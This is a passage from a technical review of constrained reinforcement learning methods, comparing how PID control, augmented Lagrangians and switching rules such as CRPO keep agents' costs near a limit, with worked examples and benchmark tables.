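Dual ascent exceeded the limit in four of the 16 rows, by at most 2.8. PID exceeded it in seven, once by 17.5 and once by 17.8. At the limits of 10 and 25, dual ascent finished within 3 units of the limit in 11 of 12 rows, as complementary slackness predicts, while PID did so in only four. Fixed multipliers finished far above the limit in some rows and far below it in others, even though Spoor and colleagues had chosen them to match the limit.

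Spoor and colleagues counted a method as best if it earned the highest reward among those that stayed within the limit. By that standard, dual ascent was best in seven rows, PID in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In one row, no method stayed within the limit. They conclude that the best choice depends on the task and the limit.

PID's mean cost of 24.9 on PointButton1 counts as a success, but the standard deviation across the ten runs was 8.4, so several runs probably ended above the limit of 25.

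### The choice of gains

The comparison is weak evidence about PID control in general, because Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting, K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and K_D = 0. With a constant error of 10, the integral term grows by 0.001 per update, so raising λ by 1 takes 1,000 updates in a run of about 1,750. The proportional term adds only 0.001 to λ at the same error.

On PointGoal1, training seems to have ended before the PID controller could bring the cost down to the limit. When the limit dropped from 25 to 10, the final cost under dual ascent fell from 25.5 to 9.1, but under PID it fell only from 30.8 to 27.5. At the limit of 10, the PID agent also earned more than three times the reward of the dual ascent agent, because it was still behaving much as it did at 25.

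The team trained its agents with OmniSafe (2023), an open-source safe reinforcement learning library that lets users choose the optimizer that updates λ in dual ascent. Dual ascent had a learning rate of 0.035, so a plain gradient step would raise λ by 0.35 for an error of 10. With Adam, a common choice that scales each step by the recent size of the gradient, λ would move by roughly 0.035. Either way, dual ascent was at least 35 times faster than the integral term of the PID controller.

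Spoor and colleagues describe their gains as the most common in practice, but other published gains are far larger. Stooke and colleagues used a K_P of 0.25 or 1 in their main tests. FSRL, another open-source library, defaults to a K_P of 0.05, a K_I of 0.0005 and a K_D of 0.1. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that more could be learned about the method from a wider search.

No single set of gains suits every task. If the reward and cost slopes are constant, critical damping requires K_P = 2√(K_I/G), where G measures how strongly the policy's cost responds to a change in λ. G differs between tasks and changes during training. Multiplying every reward by 10 also multiplies λ* by 10, so the gains have to grow with the reward scale too. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. On PointGoal1, their learning curves were then almost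 identical with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. Spoor and colleagues used the same rescaling, so reward scale does not explain their weak PID results.

An error in the formula can do more damage than poorly chosen gains. OmniSafe's documentation page *Lagrange Multiplier* gives an equation that adds the three PID terms to the previous λ. The library's PID code instead computes λ afresh each time, as Stooke and colleagues do. Implementing the documented equation would produce a different controller, in which the proportional term acts as an integral and the integral term as a double integral. In the two-speed example with K_D = 0, that controller's oscillations would grow.

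### Disturbance rejection

In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a controller that adjusts its own gains. It uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), an engineering method that treats everything unknown about a system as one quantity, the disturbance, and tries to cancel it. In their model, the acceleration of cost equals the disturbance f minus the multiplier λ. The disturbance includes reward learning's tendency to raise cost, noise in the estimates and every other effect of the changing policy.

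The controller has two new parts. The first is an observer that continually estimates the disturbance f from how fast cost is changing and the λ already applied. The controller adds this estimate to λ to cancel the disturbance, and a gain ω_o sets how quickly the estimate adapts. The second is a moving target r(t), which starts at the current cost and gradually approaches d without oscillating, so the controller does not respond to a large initial violation with an equally large penalty. If cost starts steady at 60, with a limit of 25 and a speed parameter of 0.1, the target is about 51 after 10 updates, 39 after 20 and 28 after 40.

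Substituting the observer into the update gives a PID rule for the gap between cost and r, plus a small correction for the target's own acceleration. Its gains are

K_P = k_ap + ω_o k_ad, K_I = ω_o k_ap, K_D = k_ad + ω_o

where k_ap and k_ad are two settings that the designer chooses. If the target stays at d, the result is ordinary PID. Zhang and colleagues therefore claim that PID and dual ascent are both special cases of their method.

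The algebra is correct, but the paper's stability results assume that k_ap, k_ad and ω_o are all positive. Solving the three equations shows that this is possible only if K_P K_D is greater than K_I. Dual ascent fails this condition because its K_P and K_D are zero. So does the PID baseline in the paper's experiments, whose gains of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01 would require a k_ad of about −0.08. ADRC is probably better described as a PID controller with a moving target and self-adjusting gains.

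The experiments covered 12 combinations of robot and task, four base algorithms and five runs each, at a cost limit of 25. Zhang and colleagues report that, during training, ADRC cut the violation rate by up to 74%, the average size of violations by up to 89% and average cost by up to 67%. On RacecarGoal with PPO, 81% of training episodes exceeded the limit under dual ascent, 72% under PID and 47% under ADRC. On CarButton with TD3, however, about 99% of episodes exceeded the limit under all three methods.

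Both new parts of ADRC seem to help. In a further RacecarGoal test, the violation rate was 33% for the full method and 79% for PID. Removing one part raised ADRC's rate to 54% and removing the other raised it to 65%, although two of the paper's tables are inconsistent about which removal gave which rate.

A lower average cost could come from less overshoot or from settling below the limit. In theory it should come from less overshoot, because the target converges to d, the integral term removes any lasting gap between cost and target, and the paper proves that cost converges to d in its simplified model. Zhang and colleagues obtain a lasting margin only in a variant whose target is d − ε, for some chosen ε.

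The measurements do not fit this account. Zhang and colleagues say that policies usually start far from safe, so a cost that glided down to 25 and stayed there would average more than 25 over training. With TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, the ADRC average was 20.5 on CarGoal and 22.0 on RacecarGoal. These agents must have spent much of training below the limit. Tests of final policies on two Velocity tasks also found margins:

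| Task and base algorithm | PID: cost | PID: episodes over limit | ADRC: cost | ADRC: episodes over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, PPO | 22.4 | 28% | 16.8 | 14% |
| Swimmer, TRPO | 21.3 | 38% | 19.0 | 12% |
| Hopper, PPO | 48.2 | 30% | 8.2 | 25% |
| Hopper, TRPO | 18.7 | 30% | 12.9 | 11% |

The ADRC agents finished between 6 and 17 units below the limit. Training may have ended too early, or the one-sided derivative term may have caused the gap. To guarantee stability, the method keeps ω_o above a bound that depends on a sensitivity estimated from how sharply cost has changed so far. With the paper's usual k_ap = 0.1 and k_ad = 0.01, an estimated sensitivity of 1 requires ω_o to exceed 90. K_D would then also exceed 90, compared with 0.01 in the PID baseline. With a gain that large, ordinary noise in the cost estimates could keep λ above λ* and hold cost below the limit. If so,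 the margin is a side effect that the designer cannot set in advance.

Staying off the cost limit is not a dependable side effect of reducing oscillation either. In a case study on CarCircle, a trained ADRC agent incurred a cost of 132 in one run of 5,000 steps, or about 26 per 1,000 steps, which is almost exactly at the limit. The PID agent incurred 320 and the dual ascent agent 496.

A large margin also does not ensure that every episode stays within the limit. The Hopper agent trained with PPO and ADRC had an average cost of 8.2, a third of the limit of 25, but a quarter of its episodes still exceeded the limit.

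## Augmented Lagrangian methods

PID control changes only how λ is updated, whereas an augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty to the policy's objective that grows with the square of the gap between expected cost and the limit. Hestenes and Powell proposed the idea for general constrained optimization in 1969.

### The quadratic penalty

With g again standing for J_C − d and a penalty strength c > 0, the augmented Lagrangian is

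L_c(π, λ) = J_R − [max(0, λ + cg)² − λ²] / 2c

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) derives this formula by turning the inequality into an equation. A slack variable s ≥ 0 represents the unused part of the allowance, so the constraint becomes g + s = 0, and a quadratic term penalizes any departure from zero. For a given policy, the best s is max(0, −g − λ/c), and substituting this value gives the formula.

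The maximum splits the objective into two cases:

- If g > −λ/c, the objective is J_R − λg − (c/2)g², which is the ordinary Lagrangian minus a quadratic penalty.
- If g ≤ −λ/c, the objective is J_R plus a constant, so the agent simply pursues reward.

The penalty therefore starts when cost reaches d − λ/c, which is below the limit d. With d = 25, λ = 1 and c = 0.2, it starts when cost reaches 20.

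When the policy takes a gradient step, the weight on cost is max(0, λ + cg) instead of λ. This effective weight responds at once to the current cost. The multiplier changes more slowly:

λ ← λ + K_I max(g, −λ/c)

While the penalty is active, the λ update is dual ascent. When cost is so low that the penalty is inactive, λ shrinks by a fixed fraction, K_I/c, at each update. The classical method sets K_I = c, which reduces the rule to λ ← max(0, λ + cg). Belouadah and colleagues warn that using the same value for K_I and c can make λ grow too aggressively in deep reinforcement learning, where cost estimates are noisy.

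### A unique best policy in the two-speed example

With the ordinary Lagrangian, every policy in the two-speed example is equally good at λ = 1. The quadratic penalty breaks the tie. With c = 0.2 and λ = 1:

| Expected cost x | Effective weight on cost | Ordinary Lagrangian | Augmented Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 25 | 22.5 |
| 22.5 | 0.5 | 25 | 24.4 |
| 25 | 1 | 25 | 25 |
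| 27.5 | 1.5 | 25 | 24.4 |
| 30 | 2 | 25 | 22.5 |

The only maximum is at x = 25, or p = 0.25, which is the constrained optimum.

An error in the multiplier also changes the policy's cost less. While the penalty is active, the best policy for a given λ has an expected cost of 25 + (1 − λ)/c. At λ = 0.9 that is 25.5, compared with 100 under the ordinary Lagrangian. If training starts at λ = 0 and finds the best policy before every multiplier update, the first policy has a cost of 30. The classical update then raises λ by 0.2 × 5 to exactly 1, and the second policy has a cost of 25. The same procedure never settles with the ordinary Lagrangian.

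The multiplier is still necessary. With λ fixed at zero, the penalty would leave cost at 25 + 1/c, which is 30 for c = 0.2. Reducing the excess over the limit of 25 to 0.1 would require c = 10.

### The choice of penalty strength

As c approaches zero, (c/2)g² vanishes and the cost at which the penalty starts goes to minus infinity, leaving the ordinary Lagrangian. At c = 0.001 and λ = 1, a policy that never acts fast scores 24.7 in the two-speed example, against 25 for the optimum. The maximum is still in the right place, but so small a difference would barely guide an optimizer toward it.

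A large c makes the problem ill-conditioned, meaning that the objective curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. The penalty adds a curvature of about c|∇g|² in the direction that changes cost and almost none elsewhere. Steps must be small enough for the sharpest direction, which slows progress in the others. Suppose |∇g| is 1, the reward has a curvature of 0.1 in a direction that leaves cost unchanged, and the step size is 1/c. Each step then closes half of the remaining distance to the optimum in that direction when c = 0.2, but only 0.1% when c = 100.

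Too large a penalty can also bring back the oscillations it was meant to remove. If the policy in the two-speed example takes steps of size 1 with λ fixed at 1, each step multiplies the gap between cost and the limit by 1 − c. When c is above 2, each step near the limit overshoots it by more than the previous gap, and cost keeps swinging above and below the limit of 25.

### The relation to PI control

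In continuous time, the two-speed example with an active penalty becomes

ẋ = 1 − λ − c(x − 25)

λ̇ = K_I(x − 25)

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives ẍ + cẋ + K_I(x − 25) = 0. This is the equation for proportional-integral (PI) control with K_P = c, so c = 0.2 again gives critical damping when K_I is 0.01.

The two methods also need corresponding starting values to behave the same way. If a PI controller starts at x = 20 with a total weight of 1 on cost, cost rises to 25 without exceeding it. An augmented Lagrangian has to start at λ = 2 to follow the same path, because its penalty subtracts 1 from the weight at x = 20. If it starts at λ = 1, cost briefly overshoots to about 25.7.

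With many policy parameters, the penalty adds c∇g∇gᵀ and cg∇²g to Platt and Barr's damping matrix. The first term is the friction that proportional control adds. PI control with K_P = c also produces the second term, because the damping matrix already contains λ∇²g, and λ includes K_P g under PI control.

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, proved the correspondence for discrete steps. For constraints of the form g = 0, the two methods produce exactly the same sequence of policies under these conditions:

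- K_P equals c, and both stay constant.
- The starting multipliers correspond.
- The policy takes one gradient step per multiplier update. The step can come from any optimizer that uses only gradients, including Adam.

For an inequality such as J_C ≤ d, the two methods produce different sequences because they apply the maximum with zero at different points. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien show that both still converge locally to the same solutions, provided that λ* is positive whenever the constraint holds with equality. The methods also converge at the same speed if K_I is close enough to c.

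PI control can therefore reach optima that dual ascent cannot. Suppose the reward in the two-speed example is x²/50, which rises ever more steeply. The constrained optimum is still x = 25 with λ* = 1, but at λ = 1 the ordinary Lagrangian has its minimum there. The damping is −0.04, and under dual ascent any small swing more than triples with each cycle. Any c or K_P above 0.04 makes the total damping positive and the optimum stable. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove more generally that, under standard regularity conditions, a large enough K_P with small enough steps makes every strict local optimum stable, and that above some finite K_P the oscillation near it disappears. That threshold depends on the solution, so designers can't calculate it in advance. Too large a K_P also causes the same ill-conditioning as too large a c.

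The equivalence fails if the policy takes several steps while λ stays fixed, because only the first step matches the augmented Lagrangian and the rest follow the gradient of the ordinary one. This matters in practice because PPO normally takes many gradient steps on each batch. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian in such cases, and also for optimizers that use second derivatives.

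### A guarantee for the last iterate

Lu and colleagues (May 2026) use the augmented Lagrangian method to prove convergence of the final policy instead of a mixture. The inner loop of their algorithm improves the policy on L_c with λ fixed, until the result is within a tolerance of the maximum. The outer loop then updates λ with K_I = c/2. The method is "inexact" because the inner loop can stop early, although its tolerance has to shrink in proportion to 1/t², where t counts the outer iterations.

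The main obstacle to the proof is that L_c is not concave in the policy, so gradient steps could in principle stop at a poor solution. The proof avoids this by representing a policy by its occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. Reward and cost are linear in these numbers, so the augmented Lagrangian is concave in them and standard theory applies. The algorithm does not need to compute the occupancy measure.

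For a target accuracy ε, the final policy's reward is within about ε of the best permitted reward, and its cost exceeds the limit by at most about ε. Reaching this accuracy takes on the order of 1/ε² outer iterations. Outer iteration t needs about t² inner steps, and the sum of t² over T iterations grows as T³, so the total is on the order of 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations. Reducing ε tenfold multiplies the bounds on outer iterations and gradient evaluations by 100 and a million, respectively. These are worst-case bounds, and the tests needed far less computation.

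The theorem for small problems applies when the policy stores a separate probability for every action in every state. It assumes that each state has a positive probability of being the starting state, and the bound grows quickly as the smallest of these probabilities falls. It also assumes that some policy satisfies the constraint by a positive margin.

Lu and colleagues prove the same 1/ε⁶ rate for log-linear policies, which compute action probabilities from a limited set of features. For this rate to hold, the policy class must reproduce each ideal update almost perfectly. The permitted error appears in the theorem as order 1/ε¹⁶, but the proof requires order ε¹⁶. At ε = 0.1 that is 10⁻¹⁶, apart from constants, so the theorem hardly applies to any realistic set of features, and it does not cover neural networks.

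Earlier methods with last-iterate guarantees regularize the policy and the multiplier, typically with a bonus for random actions and a penalty on λ². Some have faster proven rates on small problems, including one of 1/ε². But regularization changes where cost settles. In the two-speed example, adding a penalty of (τ/2)λ² on the multiplier makes cost settle at 25 + τ and adds damping of only K_I τ. Critical damping with K_I = 0.01 would need τ = 20, so cost would settle at 45. The augmented Lagrangian provides the same damping with c = 0.2, and cost still settles at 25.

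### Cliff World and the Velocity tasks

Lu and colleagues first tested the method on Constrained Cliff World, a grid of 21 states. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and incurs a cost of 1 for falling off a cliff. The limit on the expected discounted cost is 0.17. A standard primal-dual method kept oscillating, while the augmented Lagrangian converged smoothly to the best policy within the limit, using ten multiplier updates with 100 policy steps for each.

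The comparison with regularized methods was closer. Ding and colleagues' method and one other converged without visible oscillation. ReLOAD oscillated rapidly at first and then converged, and Müller and colleagues' method never reached the optimum. With log-linear policies, the augmented Lagrangian still converged reliably, but ReLOAD and a linear version of Ding and colleagues' method did poorly. PPO-Lagrangian did about as well as the augmented Lagrangian, but it has no guarantee.

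For the Safety-Gymnasium Velocity tasks, Lu and colleagues train neural network policies with the same two loops. The algorithm recomputes the effective weight λ + cg from each new batch but updates λ only once every ten batches. It is therefore close to a PI controller whose integral term changes only every tenth batch.

They combined the method with PPO and with softmax policy mirror ascent (SPMA), a newer policy optimizer. The baselines were PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which chooses each policy change by solving a small optimization problem that includes the cost limit. Each method had five training runs, and each final policy ran for ten episodes. With a limit of 25, the average final costs were as follows, with rewards in brackets:

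| Task | SPMA, augmented | PPO, augmented | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 22.3 (3,202) | 27.4 (3,043) | 20.0 (3,224) | 13.7 (3,011) |
| HalfCheetah | 24.3 (2,933) | 17.9 (2,934) | 17.3 (3,010) | 31.2 (2,686) |
| Hopper | 18.9 (1,687) | 15.1 (1,644) | 18.4 (1,675) | 28.9 (1,683) |

The augmented Lagrangian has no clear advantage over PPO-Lagrangian here. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit on all three tasks and earned the most reward on two, even though Lu and colleagues had removed the usual rescaling of the objective by λ from every baseline. CPO looks worst, but its step sizes were fixed, while those of the other methods were chosen from several values.

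Lu and colleagues report that the SPMA version stayed closest to the limit during training, oscillated least, and satisfied the constraint most consistently. Their own figures support the last claim only on Hopper, where the worst SPMA run had a cost of 22.3, compared with 32.7 for the worst PPO-Lagrangian run. The worst SPMA run had a higher cost than the worst PPO-Lagrangian run on both Ant (32.2 compared with 22.7) and HalfCheetah (26.9 compared with 21.8).

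These "worst" figures appear to be averages for whole runs, because the published percentiles are spaced exactly as interpolation between five values would space them. They therefore don't show how often individual episodes exceed the limit. The margins in the table are also hard to attribute to the method, because Lu and colleagues picked the settings with the highest reward among those whose cost met a slightly relaxed limit, which excludes many settings that end with a cost above 25.

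### Corrections scaled by the distance to the limit

Dai and colleagues combined augmented Lagrangians with PPO before this theory appeared, publishing Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization (APPO) in 2023. According to Belouadah and colleagues, APPO applies the formula above to PPO's estimates of reward and cost, with K_I = c. Dai and colleagues proved that a sufficiently large finite c gives the penalized problem the same optimal solutions as the original.

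Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), the method of Belouadah and colleagues, replaces the fixed penalty strength with one that depends on how sharply cost responds to the policy's parameters. If cost exceeds the limit by g, the smallest parameter change that removes the excess, treating cost as locally linear, has length g/|∇g|. This is the distance to the limit. CSPO aims to remove only a fraction α of the violation, so it subtracts

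(α/2) w max(0, g)², with w = 1/|∇g|²

from the Lagrangian, which makes the effective weight on cost λ + αw max(0, g). A violation on a steep part of the cost function gets a mild correction, because a small step is enough to fix it. On a flat part, the correction is stronger. The algorithm computes w once per batch, restricts it to a set range and smooths it over time, since estimates of ∇g are noisy.

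In the two-speed example with p as the parameter, |∇g| is 100. At p = 0.35 the cost is 35, and the distance to the limit is 0.1. With α = 0.3, the correction alone is meant to lower p by 0.03, which would bring the cost to 32.

Unlike the standard augmented Lagrangian, CSPO applies no penalty below the limit. Belouadah and colleagues use this to prove that CSPO keeps the original solutions. For any policy that satisfies the constraint, the extra term and its slope are both zero, so the first-order conditions for an optimum do not change. But the one-sided term also does not break ties, so at λ = 1 in the two-speed example, every policy with p ≤ 0.25 is still equally good.

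The swings nevertheless die out. In one example, x is the parameter, so w = 1, with α = 0.2, K_I = 0.01 and the usual start at x = 20 and λ = 1. Cost crosses the limit of 25 after 16 updates, as under dual ascent, because nothing damps it below the limit. Above the limit the correction applies, so cost peaks at about 26.8 instead of 30, then falls back toward 25 without crossing it again.

Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a limit of 25 and five runs each. They averaged over the last 100 rounds of data collection and discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the results. The costs, with rewards in brackets, include these:

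| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 24.5 (3,232) | 24.3 (3,134) | 25.3 (3,190) |
| Humanoid | 18.0 (6,497) | 25.5 (6,415) | 26.4 (6,417) |
| HalfCheetah | 15.5 (2,008) | 24.6 (1,841) | 24.2 (2,798) |
| Hopper | 7.1 (1,692) | 22.6 (607) | 21.4 (1,579) |
| Swimmer | 4.8 (91) | 30.5 (64) | 24.7 (67) |
| CarButton | 23.4 (0.7) | 25.8 (0.5) | 32.7 (−1.4) |
| CarGoal | 24.0 (27.1) | 26.8 (27.7) | 24.6 (6.2) |
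| PointButton | 24.4 (10.2) | 24.1 (9.1) | 24.0 (1.4) |
| PointGoal | 23.7 (23.8) | 22.0 (21.8) | 25.1 (6.4) |

CSPO stayed within the limit on all nine tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian and PID each exceeded it on four. CSPO also earned the most reward of any method in the table that met the limit, on every task except HalfCheetah. Some of this advantage may come from tuning. Belouadah and colleagues used α = 0.85 for the five locomotion tasks and 0.3 for the four navigation tasks, but gave APPO a single penalty strength of 0.2. Their list of settings omits the PID gains, so PID's very low navigation rewards are hard to interpret.

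CSPO also recovered quickly from violations. On PointGoal, it took an average of 3.1 rounds to return to the limit, compared with 4.1 for APPO, 6.5 for PID and 7.1 for PPO-Lagrangian. Of the six methods compared, CSPO was the fastest on six tasks and APPO on the other three. Since both methods penalize violations directly, this is good evidence that a quadratic term shortens violations. Violations did not always become rarer, however. CSPO had 66 violating rounds on PointGoal against 112 for PPO-Lagrangian, but on Ant the two were almost equal, at 123 and 122.

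On Ant and the four navigation tasks, CSPO's final cost was less than 2 below the limit, as an exact solution's should be. On the other four tasks, the margin was between 7 and 20 and varied widely between runs. The one-sided correction may be responsible, because when cost estimates are noisy it can hold cost below the limit, as the one-sided derivative term in PID control can. The larger α on the locomotion tasks would strengthen this effect. APPO, whose penalty works on both sides of the limit, had final costs between 23.1 and 25.3 on Ant, Humanoid, HalfCheetah, Hopper, CarGoal, PointButton and PointGoal.

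### Penalties on single states and actions

A constraint can also apply to each state separately instead of to the average episode. Different states may then need different weights on cost, so *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network* uses a neural network to provide a multiplier for each state. Per-state constraints define a different problem from a CMDP, so an agent trained this way may end below an average cost limit only because its constraint is stricter.

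*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the penalty to individual actions. Its policy is a diffusion model, which starts from a random action and refines it in several steps. It can represent several separate good actions in one state, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, whereas the usual bell-shaped policy has to center on one. The Lagrangian steers the refinement toward actions with a better trade-off between reward and cost.

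With the ordinary Lagrangian, swings in λ kept changing which actions the policy favored, and errors in the estimated costs made some actions look good when they weren't. Cheng and colleagues' Augmented Lagrangian-Guided Diffusion (ALGD) instead uses the augmented Lagrangian, whose penalty term adds curvature near the limit. In their experiments, λ became much steadier and ALGD met the cost limit on every task. The penalty was not enough by itself, since adding it to soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm whose policy draws actions from a bell-shaped distribution, brought no consistent improvement.

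Cheng and colleagues also state that the penalty leaves the optimal distribution of actions unchanged at λ*, but this seems inconsistent with their formulas. Where the penalty is active, the objectives with and without it differ by (c/2) times the squared gap between an action's expected cost and the limit, so they rank actions identically only in special cases. A CMDP allows a risky action if safer ones compensate for it, but ALGD penalizes it regardless. This may be why λ fell to zero in their runs after cost reached the limit. If so, ALGD solves a somewhat stricter problem than the CMDP and could end with cost below the limit.

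### The resting point

If the limit binds, the standard augmented Lagrangian settles exactly on it, as PID control does, so an exact solution has no margin. The quadratic penalty and its slope are both zero at the limit, so the penalty coefficient c affects how training approaches the limit but not where it ends.

An approximate solution may fall on either side of the cost limit. In the two-speed example, the best policy for a given λ has a cost of 25 + (1 − λ)/c, so if the multiplier approaches 1 from below, every policy along the way exceeds the limit. Lu and colleagues start λ at zero and move it by half the classical step. With c = 0.2 and an exact inner loop, this gives costs of 30, 27.5, 26.25 and so on. Starting with λ above 1 would instead keep every policy below the limit. Belouadah and colleagues saw something similar in CSPO: with a high initial λ of 0.1, agents persistently stayed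 below the allowed cost and earned less reward.

The proofs permit these small violations. Lu and colleagues' theorem allows the final policy to exceed the limit by about ε, and the convergence result for CSPO has a similar tolerance. Neither includes a lower bound on the margin. A small excess can also make single episodes noticeably more likely to violate the limit. In the two-speed example, the episode violation rate rises from about 45% to about 54% if training stops at an expected cost of 26 instead of 25.

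## Switching between reward and cost updates: CRPO

PID control and augmented Lagrangians damp the multiplier's swings, whereas *CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021) removes the multiplier. Its method, constraint-rectified policy optimization, improves reward while cost is acceptable and reduces cost when it is not, without combining the two in one objective. The idea predates its use in reinforcement learning; *Optimization via First-Order Switching Methods* (2025) credits the mathematician Naum Shor with the switching gradient method for general constrained problems.

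### The algorithm

Each update has four steps:

1. Estimate the future reward and future cost of each action under the current policy.
2. Average the cost estimates to get an estimate of J_C.
3. If this estimate is at most d + η, add the policy to a set N₀ and take one step that increases reward.
4. Otherwise, take one step that reduces cost and ignore reward.

The tolerance η is a small positive number. At the end of training, the algorithm returns a policy picked at random from N₀. The steps can use any policy optimizer, including PPO and TRPO. If there are several constraints, a cost step targets any one that the policy violates.

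CRPO's main advantage is that it responds faster than dual ascent, which keeps pushing cost down after it has returned to the limit. CRPO stops as soon as a cost estimate passes the test. The designer also doesn't have to choose a starting value, step size or upper bound for λ.

CRPO is in effect an extreme form of proportional control. With the objective divided by 1 + λ, a very large K_P would put all the weight on reward when the cost is below the threshold and all of it on cost when it is above. The multiplier is reflected only in how often each kind of step occurs. With plain gradient steps, the run settles when the reward and cost steps cancel out, which happens when a fraction λ*/(1 + λ*) of the updates are cost steps.

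CRPO's weak point is that it chooses each update by checking whether a noisy cost estimate exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 25.5, an estimate of 25.4 leads to a reward update and an estimate of 25.6 leads to a cost update.

### The two-speed example at the threshold

In the two-speed example with steps of 1, η = 0.5 and exact cost estimates, the agent starts at x = 20 and cost climbs by 1 per update to 25. That is below the threshold of 25.5, so the agent takes another reward step, to 26. Since 26 is above the threshold, the next update is a cost step back to 25, and cost alternates between 25 and 26 for the rest of the run. Half of these alternating updates are cost steps, as expected with λ* = 1.

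The swings are much smaller than the range of 20 to 30 under dual ascent, but only because the steps are small:

| Step size | Policy that passes | Policy that fails | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 9% or 84% |
| 1 | 25 | 26 | 45% or 54% |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 25.6 | 49% or 50% |

Small steps remove the oscillation but leave the agent's cost at d + η, slightly over the limit d. CRPO takes a reward step whenever the policy's cost is at or below this threshold, so if the limit binds, the update rule itself drives cost up to the threshold.

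### The guarantee

For small problems, Xu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the returned policy's reward is within a constant times 1/√T of the best permitted reward, where T is the number of updates. Its cost exceeds the limit by at most a similar amount. The tolerance must shrink at the same rate, so with 100 times as many updates, the tolerance and both error bounds are one tenth the size.

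The cost bound follows almost directly from the test. Every policy in N₀ had an estimated cost of at most d + η, so its true cost exceeds the limit by at most η plus the estimation error. This is stronger than the usual guarantee for mixture policies, which lets low-cost policies offset high-cost ones. Only the reward bound relies on averaging over the random draw.

The tolerance is needed to prove the reward bound. The proof tracks the distance between the current policy and the best permitted policy, π*. Each cost step starts from a policy whose cost exceeds that of π* by about η or more, so it must bring the policy closer to π* if the steps and errors are small enough. The distance can't fall below zero, so cost steps can't take up the whole run. Either N₀ becomes large enough for the reward steps to approach the optimum, or the policies in N₀ already earn at least as much as π* on average.

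When the policy is a two-layer neural network, the bounds include an extra error term that further training does not remove. This term shrinks as m^(−1/8), where m is the network's width, so halving it requires a network 256 times as wide.

The theorems do not cover the last iterate, which may be a policy that has just failed the test, and they do not bound how far the rejected policies exceed the limit. In the two-speed example with steps of 1, half of the policies violate the limit once cost has reached it. CRPO can also start from an unsafe policy, which is convenient in a simulator, but a real robot could spend early training over the limit.

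In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that CRPO oscillates near the limit and cannot "remember" the best permitted policy it has found. Their variant returns the highest-reward policy among those that passed the cost test, instead of a random one. The test still allows costs above the limit, up to a tolerance. With noisy estimates, choosing by reward may also favor policies that passed only because the algorithm underestimated their cost.

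### Cartpole and Acrobot

Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two classic control tasks, each with two cost constraints. In Cartpole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole for up to 200 steps and earns a reward of 1 per step. It incurs one cost when the cart enters any of five zones on the track and another when the pole leans more than 6 degrees. In Acrobot, the agent earns reward for raising the tip of a two-link pendulum to a set height over 500 steps and incurs costs for applying torque while a link swings in a prohibited direction.

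The team compared CRPO with a primal-dual method, using TRPO and the same network size for both, with ten runs each. They set CRPO's η to 0.5. For the multiplier, they tried several step sizes and kept the best for each task, which was 0.005 for Cartpole and 0.0005 for Acrobot. The tenfold difference supports their point that multipliers need tuning.

CRPO brought costs within the limits much sooner than the primal-dual method and earned more reward. The primal-dual method also satisfied the constraints eventually, but its costs were less stable and tended to be too high or too low. Xu and colleagues report that CRPO tracked the constraints "almost exactly to the limit" and consider this an advantage, because an agent that explores the boundary gives up no reward.

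These results are learning curves averaged over ten runs, which could hide swings in single runs, and they don't include episode violation rates. In a further test on Acrobot, values of η from 0.5 to 10 produced almost identical curves, and Xu and colleagues conclude that η needs little tuning. But if cost settled at d + η, it should have been 9.5 higher at η = 10 than at η = 0.5. Perhaps the difference was too small to see relative to the costs of a 500-step episode, or large TRPO steps masked it.

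Keeping cost exactly at the limit is good only if that much cost is acceptable. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that no amount is acceptable for costs such as collisions with people, so they set the limit at zero. They contend that with this limit, when violations are hard to eliminate, CRPO makes almost only cost updates and hardly learns the task.

Their analysis of CPO, which also takes pure cost steps after a violation, shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent must enter a room to earn any reward, and one of the two actions inside is dangerous. The best policy enters and takes the safe action. But a pure cost step also makes the agent less likely to enter, because staying out reduces cost too, and under a zero limit CPO never reverses this. Wagner and colleagues instead require each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, which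 leaves room to improve reward. They prove that, in finite problems, an idealized version of this method converges to zero cost and the highest reward compatible with it.

### Softened switching

Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the switch but add a middle setting. They attribute CRPO's back-and-forth near the limit to conflicting gradients, where a reward step undoes the previous cost step. Their method, PCRPO, defines a band from d + h⁻ to d + h⁺, with h⁻ usually negative and h⁺ positive. Above the band it takes cost steps and below it reward steps. Inside the band, it combines the two directions:

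- If the angle between them is at most 90 degrees, it averages them.
- If the angle is larger, it first removes from each direction the part that works against the other, then averages what is left.

A small step in the combined direction improves both reward and cost whenever that is possible. On the return–cost frontier, the reward and cost directions are exactly opposed, so removing their conflicting components leaves no update. Training can therefore stop at any frontier policy inside the band. The convergence result of Gu and colleagues excludes exactly opposed gradients.

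In the two-speed example, reward and cost always conflict completely. With a band of 20 on either side of the limit, a run that starts at a cost of 0 stops at 5, one that starts at 100 stops at 45, and one that starts at 20 stays there. The cost no longer oscillates, but its starting value determines which side of the limit the agent ends on.

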